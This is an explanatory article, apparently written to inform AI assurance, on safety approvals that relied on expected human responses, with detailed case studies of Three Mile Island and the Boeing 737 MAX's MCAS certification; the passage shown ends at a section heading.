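# Accidents where safety approval assumed unrealistic human responses, and what they mean for AI assurance

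## How an expected human response enters a safety approval

Designers and regulators sometimes accept that a machine can fail dangerously because their safety argument relies on a human backstop, a person who is expected to notice the failure and act in time to prevent harm. Airline pilots, reactor operators, owners of cars with driver-assistance features and staff who ride in self-driving test cars all fill this role. In a number of accidents, the expected response came too late or not at all. They include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and several crashes of Tesla and Ford cars whose drivers had handed over the steering. Companies that build AI systems now make comparable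 claims about human reviewers, and these accidents offer some guidance on how far to trust those claims.

### Certification and safety cases

To have an airliner certified in the United States, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through analysis, tests or both, that the design complies with the rules for its type. The manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessments themselves, and the FAA reviews and accepts them, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The FAA's current rule on these assessments, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), defines them as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements.

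A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks that claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Certification starts from a rulebook rather than a claim, but in both, an expected human action is a premise. If that premise is false, the argument can fail even though every component behaves as its maker promised.

### From a fault to a required rarity

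An analyst usually starts with a functional hazard assessment, working out what would happen if each of the system's functions stopped or went wrong. Suppose a sensor sticks and the autopilot, acting on the false reading, starts an unwanted climb. The stuck sensor is the fault, and the unwanted climb is the failure condition, the system state that the safety analysis must consider. The analyst works out how that condition would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers, allowing for the phase of flight and bad weather, and then grades its severity. This grade, called the hazard classification, determines how rare the failure condition has to be.

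The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule, pairs the grades with these probabilities:

| Grade | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Significantly more work, or conditions that impair efficiency | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
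| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin | Too much work or distress for anyone to rely on the crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

A failure condition with no effect on safety has no probability limit, and a manufacturer does not have to prove that a minor one meets its limit. A catastrophic failure condition must meet its probability limit, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

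British regulators derived the numbers for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those, which gave an allowance of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. FAA guidance treats the values as aids to engineering judgement, not as targets for the accident rate, and a calculation that meets them does not always satisfy the regulator.

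According to the table's crew column, a failure condition is minor partly because the actions it requires are well within the pilots' abilities, and hazardous partly because the pilots might no longer do their jobs accurately or completely. An analyst must therefore judge how people will cope before assigning the grade, and the table includes no method for making that judgment.

### Two ways to take credit for a person

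Credit for human action is the amount by which an analyst lowers the estimated risk or severity because they expect a person to respond. The analyst can make this reduction in a calculation or in the grade they assign.

The calculation usually takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted outcome at the top and the failures and other events that could cause it branching out below. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is approximately correct when they are small. If two independent events must both happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. A human backstop falls under the second rule, because an accident requires the system to fail and the person to miss the failure or mishandle it. Nuclear risk analysts assign the human branch a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under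 defined conditions.

Aviation has mostly declined to estimate the probability of human error. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the guidance that Boeing followed for the 737 MAX, stated that estimating the probability of crew error was not feasible. It then allowed "full credit" for reasonable tasks, meaning those a crew could realistically be expected to perform correctly and when required. In fault-tree terms, full credit sets the probability of human failure to zero, which is odd if that probability cannot be estimated.

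There are reasons to assume that pilots will act correctly instead of estimating the probability that they won't. An invented number can make a guess look more precise than it is, and FAA guidance paired the assumption with a separate requirement that designers minimise the potential for hazardous crew errors. The guidance also required that pilots be able to deal with the failure in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without jeopardising their other safety tasks. The current circular keeps the view that crew error cannot be quantified, and FAA officials regard the safety that airliners have achieved under this general approach as acceptable. However, because the approach gives no probability of crew error, a reader who doubts the assumption has no figure to dispute.

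Credit for the human response is even harder to see when it is taken through the severity grade. FAA guidance counts the crew's ability to recognise a failure condition and reduce its effects as an "alleviating factor", which can make the condition less severe. Suppose a failure would destroy the aircraft if nobody intervened, but the analyst is confident that the pilots will intervene, and so grades it major. The permitted probability rises from about one in a billion per flight hour to about one in 100,000, a factor of 10,000, and the ban on single failures no longer applies. The analysis can also be simpler. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis that combines engineering judgement with numbers, but for a major one the analyst can often just compare the design with a similar system that has a good service record, or reason through it without numbers.

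If a hazard gets a lower grade because pilots are expected to respond in time, the designer may be able to use one sensor instead of two. This happened on the 737 MAX. Boeing graded unwanted activation of MCAS, the function that automatically trimmed the nose down, as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond in time. According to NTSB investigators, hazard classifications drive the requirements for equipment design, crew procedures and training, so a mistaken grade affects all three.

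The FAA now warns in its guidance that crew action is no substitute for appropriate design, and it asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or acts late. The answer shows how severe the failure would be without a timely crew response to limit it.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose a system gets into trouble once in 10,000 hours, and each time only a person can prevent an accident. Suppose also that the target is no more than one accident in 10 million hours. Then

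$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times p = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person fails when needed. The safety argument has committed itself to someone who succeeds 999 times out of 1,000, whether or not anybody wrote that down.

If the person actually fails once in 10 times, there is an accident every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times too often. In a fleet that operates for a million hours a year, people would have to rescue the system about 100 times a year. The fleet would then have ten accidents a year, rather than the one every ten years expected under the assumed failure rate. To meet the target without improving the person's response, engineers would have to make the system 100 times more reliable.

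Giving the human response full credit sets $p$ to zero in the same calculation, so the predicted number of accidents is also zero, however often the system needs a person to intervene.

### When the fault also hinders the rescuer

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right answer only if $p$ describes how people perform during *this* failure:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{person fails} \mid \text{fault})$$

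The vertical bar means "given". An average over easier occasions is not adequate, because the fault that requires someone to act may also make acting harder.

Suppose that in the same system, nine rescues in ten begin with one clear warning, and the person fails to respond properly to it once in 1,000 times. The other tenth begin with a broken sensor that also sets off several misleading alarms, and the confused person fails half the time. The overall failure rate is then about one in 20, which makes accidents about 50 times as frequent as the target allows. Nearly all of these accidents begin with the broken sensor. A test team that simulated only the clear warning would measure one failure in 1,000 and conclude in good faith that the system met its target.

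In the 737 MAX accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS. NTSB investigators found that the same reading also set off the stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Engineers have long known about this problem in hardware, where they call it common cause failure. Two pumps on one power supply, for example, can fail together if the power goes out. FAA guidance treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it calls for special attention to events that could damage both a system and its safeguard. Its examples are mostly physical, such as fires, leaking fluids and lost power, but they also include sensors that feed several systems and errors in flight crew operations. A pilot is also a safeguard, and smoke in the cockpit or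 a burst of contradictory alarms can leave the pilot unable to respond.

The dependence can also build up over months. People who have watched a system work reliably tend to monitor it less, an effect called automation complacency, so a lower fault rate may raise the rate of human failure. An analyst who updates the fault rate but not $p$ will then overstate the gain in safety.

### The parts of a response

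So far $p$ has been a single quantity, but a successful rescue has four parts. The person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, choose the right action, and carry it out in time. FAA guidance similarly refers to assumptions about a crew's ability to "detect, diagnose, and respond appropriately". US rules require cockpit alerts to get the crew's attention and to give them the information to identify the condition and determine what action, if any, is appropriate.

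Small chances of failure add up across the parts of a response. If a person gets each of four parts right 99 times in 100, provided the earlier parts went well, the whole response fails about once in 25 times. To reduce that to once in 1,000, with the risk spread evenly, each part could fail only about once in 4,000 times. Each part also takes time. If a pilot has ten seconds and spends four noticing the problem and five identifying it, one second remains for everything else. This is why FAA guidance calls for warnings to come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the worst outcome.

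Keeping the parts separate is useful because a remedy for one may not help another, or may harm it. An extra alarm can help a distracted operator notice a problem but make it harder for a busy one to diagnose it. The separation also reveals a weakness in some tests. A participant who knows which failure is coming does not have to notice or diagnose it, so the test measures little more than whether the person can perform a known procedure.

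The expected human response can fail at different stages. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of alarms but misread the state of their reactor. The Ford drivers in two fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania seem not to have noticed the hazard. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking or steering by either driver in the moments before impact.

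### Cars, where the driver is the backstop by definition

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has adopted. At Level 0, the person does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1, the system continuously helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, or partial driving automation, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may stop watching but must take control when prompted. At Level 4, no one needs to take over within the system's set conditions. At Level 5, the system is not limited in where or when it can drive.

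The levels describe how the work is divided between person and machine and do not rank cars by safety. At Level 2, according to NTSB investigators, the driver is responsible for "detecting hazards and automation failures". The car may give no warning, so the driver has to carry out all four parts of the response unprompted. At Level 3, a request from the system is meant to alert the driver to the need to respond. A developer testing a car intended to reach Level 4 may still rely on a person, by hiring a safety driver to watch the automated system and intervene when it fails.

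No US government agency has to approve any of this before a car goes on sale. Federal law requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet the applicable safety standards, and NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in those standards are for the agency's own compliance checks. When a builder of tow-truck bodies asked in November 1971 about approval of some lamp positions, NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment. The agency tests randomly selected new vehicles, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, and can order a recall if a product violates a standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*.

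An aircraft maker at least has to include its assumptions about pilots in an assessment that the FAA reviews, but a car maker can decide for itself how attentive it expects drivers to be. Outsiders may not be able to examine that judgement until after a crash.

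## Three Mile Island and the expected operator diagnosis

A US nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can run, so outsiders examine its safety analysis in advance. The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had its licence when a valve stuck open early on 28 March 1979 and water began to drain from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators feared that the system was filling up and cut the flow by more than 90%, and much of the core overheated. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979), who chaired the presidential inquiry into the accident, called the fault that started it "extremely small and unimportant".

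### How the reactor kept its fuel under water

The fuel rods in a reactor's core stay hot long after the nuclear reaction stops, because the reaction's radioactive products keep decaying, so water has to cover the rods at all times. At Three Mile Island, pumps drove this water through the core and then through two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. To keep the reactor water liquid far above its ordinary boiling point, the plant held it at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), well over 100 times atmospheric pressure.

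A tank called the pressurizer controlled that pressure. It held water below and steam above, and the steam cushioned the pressure when the water expanded or shrank. If water filled the tank, which operators called "going solid", the cushion disappeared and a small change in volume could cause a damaging surge in pressure. Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the entire system held, because the core had no level gauge.

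A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose too high and let steam out into a drain tank. If it failed to shut, operators could close the block valve in the same line. A relief valve stuck open is a loss-of-coolant accident, just as a burst pipe is. The plant's first defence against a small loss-of-coolant accident was high pressure injection, a set of pumps that forced water into the reactor when its pressure fell too low.

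### The first five minutes

The most detailed account of the crew's actions is *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study the NRC commissioned from the Essex Corporation, a consultancy. It reconstructs the first 150 minutes of the accident.

At about 4 a.m., staff were clearing used resin from a water purifier on the turbine side of the plant when water got into the air lines that worked the purifier's valves. The valves closed, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down. Emergency feed pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because someone had closed two valves before the shift and left them closed. The crew found the closed valves after about five minutes and restored the flow after about eight, by which time the steam generators had boiled dry.

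The reactor's pressure rose because less heat was leaving it. The relief valve opened about three seconds into the accident, and the reactor shut itself down at about eight seconds, both as designed. The pressure then fell, and at 2,205 psi the control system cut power to the relief valve to close it, but the valve stayed open.

At about two minutes the pressure fell to 1,640 psi and high pressure injection started automatically. The water level in the pressurizer had dipped to 158 inches, but by three and a half minutes it had risen past the high-level mark of 260 inches, on a scale where 400 meant the pressurizer was solid, or completely full of water. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water flowed up towards the opening. Once the pressure had dropped far enough, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The level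 could therefore stay high while the system as a whole emptied, even though a rising level seems to rule out a leak.

Four minutes and 38 seconds into the accident, the crew stopped one injection pump and throttled the injection valves to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that this cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and that the core would have escaped damage if the crew had not reduced the flow, even with the relief valve stuck open.

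### Two hours with the wrong diagnosis

After about six minutes the reactor water was at its boiling point. For most of the first hour, however, the shift supervisor and one of the two control room operators were busy on the turbine side, trying to restore the steam generators and to stop a condenser tank from flooding. By the end of that hour the crew had several clues to the leak, and Malone and colleagues found an innocent explanation available for each of them:

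| What the crew could observe | Actual cause | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light off | The signal to open had ended, but the valve was stuck open | An unlit light meant a closed valve |
| Pressurizer almost full | Flow towards the leak, and steam elsewhere in the system | Plenty of water over the core |
| Reactor pressure low | The leak | The pressurizer had lost its steam bubble |
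| Relief valve exhaust pipe at about 280°F, against 220°F at the safety valves | Steam escaping through the open valve | The valve had been leaking before, and had just opened briefly |
| Water in the reactor building's sump | Overflow from the drain tank, which had burst its seal | A leak in one of the steam generators |

The last of these was especially unlucky. When the crew shut off the steam generator they suspected, the pressure in the reactor building happened to fall slightly, which appeared to confirm their theory.

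The main pumps were by now vibrating because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. Operating rules required the crew to stop them, although this would end the forced flow of water through the core. The crew stopped one pair at 74 minutes and the other at 101 minutes, then tried to get the water to circulate naturally, but steam in the system prevented this. During this period the water dropped below the top of the core.

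At 138 minutes into the accident, the crew took the difference in exhaust temperatures as a sign that the relief valve might be leaking, and closed the block valve. The pressure in the building fell at once and the reactor's pressure began to rise. Radiation alarms followed at about 150 minutes, and the crew declared a site emergency at 174. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, although nearly all the radioactive iodine released by the fuel stayed inside the plant.

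### What the plant had prepared its operators to recognise

When the NRC reviewed a plant's licence application, it concentrated on large breaks, in which a main pipe bursts. A large break leaves operators little time to act, so the safety equipment has to work automatically and the analysis needs few assumptions about people. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to help or interfere. The Commission found that the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks and how likely they were.

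The neglect of small breaks is hard to excuse, because the government's own *Reactor Safety Study* had found in 1974 that they were much more likely than the large breaks used in licensing and could have the same consequences. American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. According to the Commission, the study's figures meant that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within that period.

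In effect, the plant's protection against a stuck relief valve depended on operators both leaving the injection running and working out that the valve was open so they could close the block valve. The written procedures supported neither response very well. They listed the symptoms of a loss-of-coolant accident as low pressure together with a *low* pressurizer level, but a leak from the top of the pressurizer does not produce that pattern. A separate procedure covered the stuck relief valve, but it left out the fact that the open valve would mean a loss-of-coolant accident lasting until operators closed the block valve.

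The procedure for falling pressure also did not explain when it was safe to throttle the injection. When questioned for the presidential inquiry, an official from the utility's training division agreed that an operator without such guidance would fall back on general training about the pressurizer level. Under both that training and the plant's technical specifications, operators were not to let the pressurizer go solid. They had also learned to override the automatic injection promptly, partly because reactor pressure had sometimes dipped below 1,640 psi after an ordinary turbine shutdown, when there was no leak. Routine events had therefore given them practice in the action that caused the damage on 28 March.

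Malone and colleagues judged simulators to be the best way to practise diagnosis, but simulators took up only 5 per cent of the operators' training time, and the crew had never seen the pressurizer lose its steam bubble on one. The programme still complied fully with the government's training standards. An inspector could therefore have confirmed compliance without learning whether the operators could recognise this leak.

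### The control room

The relief valve's indicator was a single red light that came on when the control system signalled the valve to open and went out when the signal ended. It therefore showed the command, not the valve's position. Malone and colleagues used US military design standards as a benchmark. These standards prohibited using an unlit lamp to mean that an action was complete, and required displays to show what the equipment had done, not merely that a control had been operated.

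The pressure and temperature of the drain tank would have revealed the open valve, and the procedure for a failed valve listed them as primary symptoms. But their gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area, and no chart recorded their readings, so an operator who walked over could not tell whether they were rising or falling. The exhaust pipe had a thermometer but no flow meter, and the crew had no guidance on how hot the pipe should be or how fast it should cool. No instrument combined the reactor's pressure and temperature to show that its water was boiling.

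Over 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. One of the plant's operators complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

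To measure such problems, Malone and colleagues mounted 280 full-size photographs of the panels on foam boards and had the crew from that morning walk through their actions in front of the photographs. They found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. On the three sub-panels the consultants scored in detail, the displays failed 91 per cent of the applicable design criteria and the labels failed 68 per cent.

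These scores show that the room was badly designed, but not how much each defect contributed. Many of the displays that were out of sight had nothing to do with the leak. The reconstruction also has gaps. Malone and colleagues assume that an operator looked at the relief valve light about three and a half minutes into the accident and ruled the valve out, and much of their timeline relies on what the crew remembered months later. The evidence that the valve light, the drain tank gauges and the procedures contributed is stronger, because each can be linked directly to a specific mistake.

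### The warnings after Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same situation. Their reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Its relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection, apparently because they trusted the level reading. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the event had no serious consequences.

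Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, saw that the reactor's low power had hidden the danger of interrupting injection. In a memo to the company's licensing manager on 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, he explained that surviving a small leak depends on the water already in the system as well as on the rate of injection. An operator who interrupts the injection therefore uses up water that the core may need later. Dunn called it "mandatory" to keep injecting at the full rate until the injection alone could carry away the reactor's heat. He warned that if the same thing had happened at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable".

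The memo's condition for the plant's safety was behaviour that the operators' training discouraged. Others had noticed the same problem. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to act wrongly in an event of this kind. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. The question also circulated among Babcock & Wilcox's managers. Yet in the 13 months between Dunn's memo and the accident, neither the company nor the regulator sent the plants a clear instruction.

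The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called this a lack of "closure": people raised important safety questions and studied them in some depth, but nobody carried them through to a decision or made sure that the operators heard about it. The incident at Davis-Besse had been a real, low-stakes test of the assumed human response, which safety analysts rarely get. The operators got half of the response wrong, and the manufacturer and the NRC both investigated without correcting the assumption.

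### How far the operators were to blame

Three inquiries looked closely at the operators' part. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident. Its 12 members came "from all walks of life", according to the news report *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, and included a resident of nearby Middletown. They questioned witnesses, including Dunn, used analyses by their own technical staff, and reported on 30 October 1979. The NRC set up a Special Inquiry Group under Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer from outside the agency. The Essex consultants worked for this group and had the much narrower task of finding out how far design, procedures and training had caused the operators' errors.

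All three accepted that the operators erred, but they disagreed mildly about how to describe it. Responding to other investigators who had named operator error as the fundamental cause, the Commission granted their main point, that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on. It described "inappropriate operator action" as the major factor that made the incident serious. But it thought this explained little, since the operators had poor training, confusing procedures and a control room unfit for emergencies, and nobody had passed on the lessons of earlier incidents. Rogovin's group also held that the crew were wrong to throttle the injection, but put much of the responsibility on conditions outside their control. It regarded the industry's main safety problems as failures of management more than of hardware.

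Malone and colleagues went furthest, concluding that the errors were "not due to operator deficiencies". They said they fully agreed with the Commission, yet the Commission had found that even senior operators lacked sufficient understanding. The two conclusions may differ mainly in how they classify the same problem. The consultants' own list of the causes of human error puts "inadequate knowledge" under the operator and "inadequate knowledge training" under training, so an analyst can record the same gap in either category.

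An earlier event at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, is good evidence that the situation produced the Three Mile Island crew's error, rather than unusual carelessness. The Davis-Besse crew saw the same misleading pair of readings and made the same mistake with the injection, and at least three specialists wrote about the danger before it happened again at Three Mile Island. However, the Davis-Besse operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew needed more than two hours, even though the exhaust temperatures were available to them throughout, so the diagnosis was possible. The Three Mile Island crew did have extra troubles, including dry steam generators and a flooding condenser tank, but two events are too few to show how much of the delay these explain.

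The Commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error explained this one. That judgement is well supported as a forecast for plants left unchanged, because the *Reactor Safety Study* gave such an accident a substantial probability and Davis-Besse had already been through most of the sequence. But "inevitable" is too strong if it implies that no simple measure could have prevented the accident. A clear instruction not to throttle the injection based on the pressurizer level would have prevented the most dangerous mistake, and Dunn's memo had given Babcock & Wilcox the substance of that instruction.

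For a safety analysis, whether operators were likely to respond as expected matters more than who was to blame. In 1978, analysts had one close precedent for how operators would respond to a stuck relief valve, and in it the operators had cut back the emergency cooling.

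## The Boeing 737 MAX and the expected pilot reaction

No airline crew had flown with MCAS when Boeing assessed what would happen if it misfired, so the company had no earlier incident like Davis-Besse to learn from. It relied on written assumptions about pilots and on simulator tests. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Neither crew reacted to the misfire as Boeing had assumed.

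### What MCAS was for

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter in the pilot's hands as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous 737 for pilots to switch without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the Lion Air crash.

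Boeing altered the aerodynamics and added MCAS, a software function that moved the stabilizer. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and changing its angle tips the aircraft's nose up or down. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting this angle with electric switches on the control wheel, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces on the stabilizer's rear edge, which can compensate for a badly set stabilizer only up to a point.

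MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, then returned the stabilizer to its earlier position once the angle fell.

### One sensor and a five-second pause

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and the computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after each power-up. The active computer used only the sensor on its own side, so one bad sensor could set off MCAS even when the other was reading correctly.

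Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the trim switches, but using them also reset it. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. This makes some sense in a real approach to a stall, where the nose may still be too high after the pilot's adjustment. But when a sensor was stuck on a high value, the measured angle never fell, so every correction started another cycle. If the pilots had left the trim switches alone, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer once and stopped.

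KNKT describes three ways out of the cycle. The pilots could stop using the electric trim, or hold the switch long enough each time to undo the whole movement. They could also flip two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, then turn a trim wheel by hand. Trimming back only a little each time was dangerous because the aircraft became more nose-heavy with every cycle. The stabilizer could travel 4.2 degrees nose-down, and the final version of MCAS could command up to 2.5 degrees at once, so two activations with little correction between them were enough to reach the limit.

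Pulling back on the column normally interrupts any electric nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was operating, because otherwise a pilot pulling back near a stall would have switched MCAS off. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the trim.

### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing gave the NTSB a list of the assumptions it had used when it assessed MCAS hazards. Four of them concerned the crew's reaction:

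- Pilots readily recognise a control input that they did not command, and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce or remove any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Crews follow the memorised procedures in which they have been trained.

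Boeing applied the same assumptions to flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The limit on skill and strength comes from a US regulation. The assumption of immediate re-trimming comes almost word for word from a passage in the FAA's flight test guide that defines "short-term" control forces. The rules allow the controls to require up to 75 pounds of pull with both hands for a short time, but only 10 pounds for a long time. To distinguish the two, the FAA wrote that testers should assume the pilot trims the force away at once, including after a failure. That may be a reasonable convention for measuring control forces, but using it to predict how a confused crew would react required separate evidence.

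Boeing also expected pilots to respond within three seconds, following what KNKT describes as FAA guidance. However, in the guidance on autopilot failures that KNKT discusses, three seconds is the minimum delay between a pilot recognising a failure in the climb, cruise or descent and a tester beginning the recovery. This minimum keeps test pilots from reacting unrealistically fast, but does not show that airline pilots will react within three seconds.

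Boeing concluded from these assumptions that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. It also expected that if the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer (one that moves without command) and follow the procedure for it, which includes flipping the cutout switches. Boeing therefore graded unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope (the speeds and manoeuvres of ordinary flying).

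The grade determined how closely the design had to be analysed. Boeing did no specific fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation, and it did not need a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each component failed. KNKT's investigators thought that such an analysis would have exposed the reliance on one sensor. Boeing did analyse false angle-of-attack readings as part of the air data system, but it assessed the failure of two sensors together, which it found extremely improbable, although one failed sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

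Under a major grade, a single sensor looked more than reliable enough. Boeing knew of 25 stick shaker activations during or shortly after take-off on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by angle-of-attack failures. That is roughly one in 10 million hours, about 100 times rarer than the major grade required. The same rate would have been borderline for a hazardous condition and 100 times too high for a catastrophic one, for which the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design whatever the rate.

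### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing first tested MCAS hazards in late 2012, with pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. One of the two scenarios began in a tightening turn and the other in level flight. To simulate MCAS activating by mistake, the test team moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop.

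Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study pilots' reaction to unwanted MCAS operation "regardless of underlying cause", so its simulator tests did not reproduce a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not experience the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts that accompanied the real fault. The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention these warnings either.

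According to KNKT, the test team let MCAS run to its limit and beyond before the pilots began to recover, which they did using only the elevators. This is fair evidence that a pilot who understood the problem could physically control the aircraft after one activation. It doesn't show whether pilots would notice or diagnose the problem, because the test had removed almost everything else that could have been wrong with the aircraft.

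Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim out each input as it came. Boeing had not tested this assumption, yet relied on it in deciding not to test repeated activation, where it mattered most.

Boeing had at least one warning about slow pilot reactions. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an MCAS test scenario in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took about ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome "catastrophic", two grades above major. This shows how much the grade depended on the assumed response time, although one pilot's reaction cannot establish how often airline crews would be that slow.

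Test pilots also know more about the aircraft's design than airline pilots do, although they train to imitate an average crew. Airline pilots took part in a separate FAA evaluation that set the MAX's training requirements.

### The 2016 expansion

The first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, about a seventh of its nose-down travel. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed larger stabilizer movements at low speed and high angles of attack. In March 2016 Boeing decided to raise the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about three-fifths of the travel, and leave it almost unchanged at high speed. The stabilizer moved at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full low-speed activation now lasted a little over nine seconds, much longer than a three-second reaction.

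Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after this change and kept the grade at major, reasoning that the high-speed case had always been more severe and had hardly changed. KNKT gives two incompatible accounts of the testing behind this decision. In one passage, pilots flew the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor. In another, Boeing simulated only the original 0.6 degrees of movement and never the 2.5 degrees. Even in the account more favourable to Boeing, the simulation reproduced the stabilizer movement without the failure that would cause it, and Boeing did not consider repeated false activations.

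Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the larger limit and updated a description of the automatic flight system, but it did not update the stabilizer safety assessment. KNKT's investigators concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists might not have known about the change. After an 18-month investigation by its Democratic majority staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure placed blame more broadly, on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among the company's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

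Also in March 2016, Boeing began proposing to the FAA that MCAS be left out of pilots' manuals and the list of differences from the earlier 737. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it and that existing procedures covered a misfire. The FAA agreed, so a crew facing a misfire would have to recognise the effects of a function that nobody had told them about. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the failure that later occurred.

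### Three flights with the same fault

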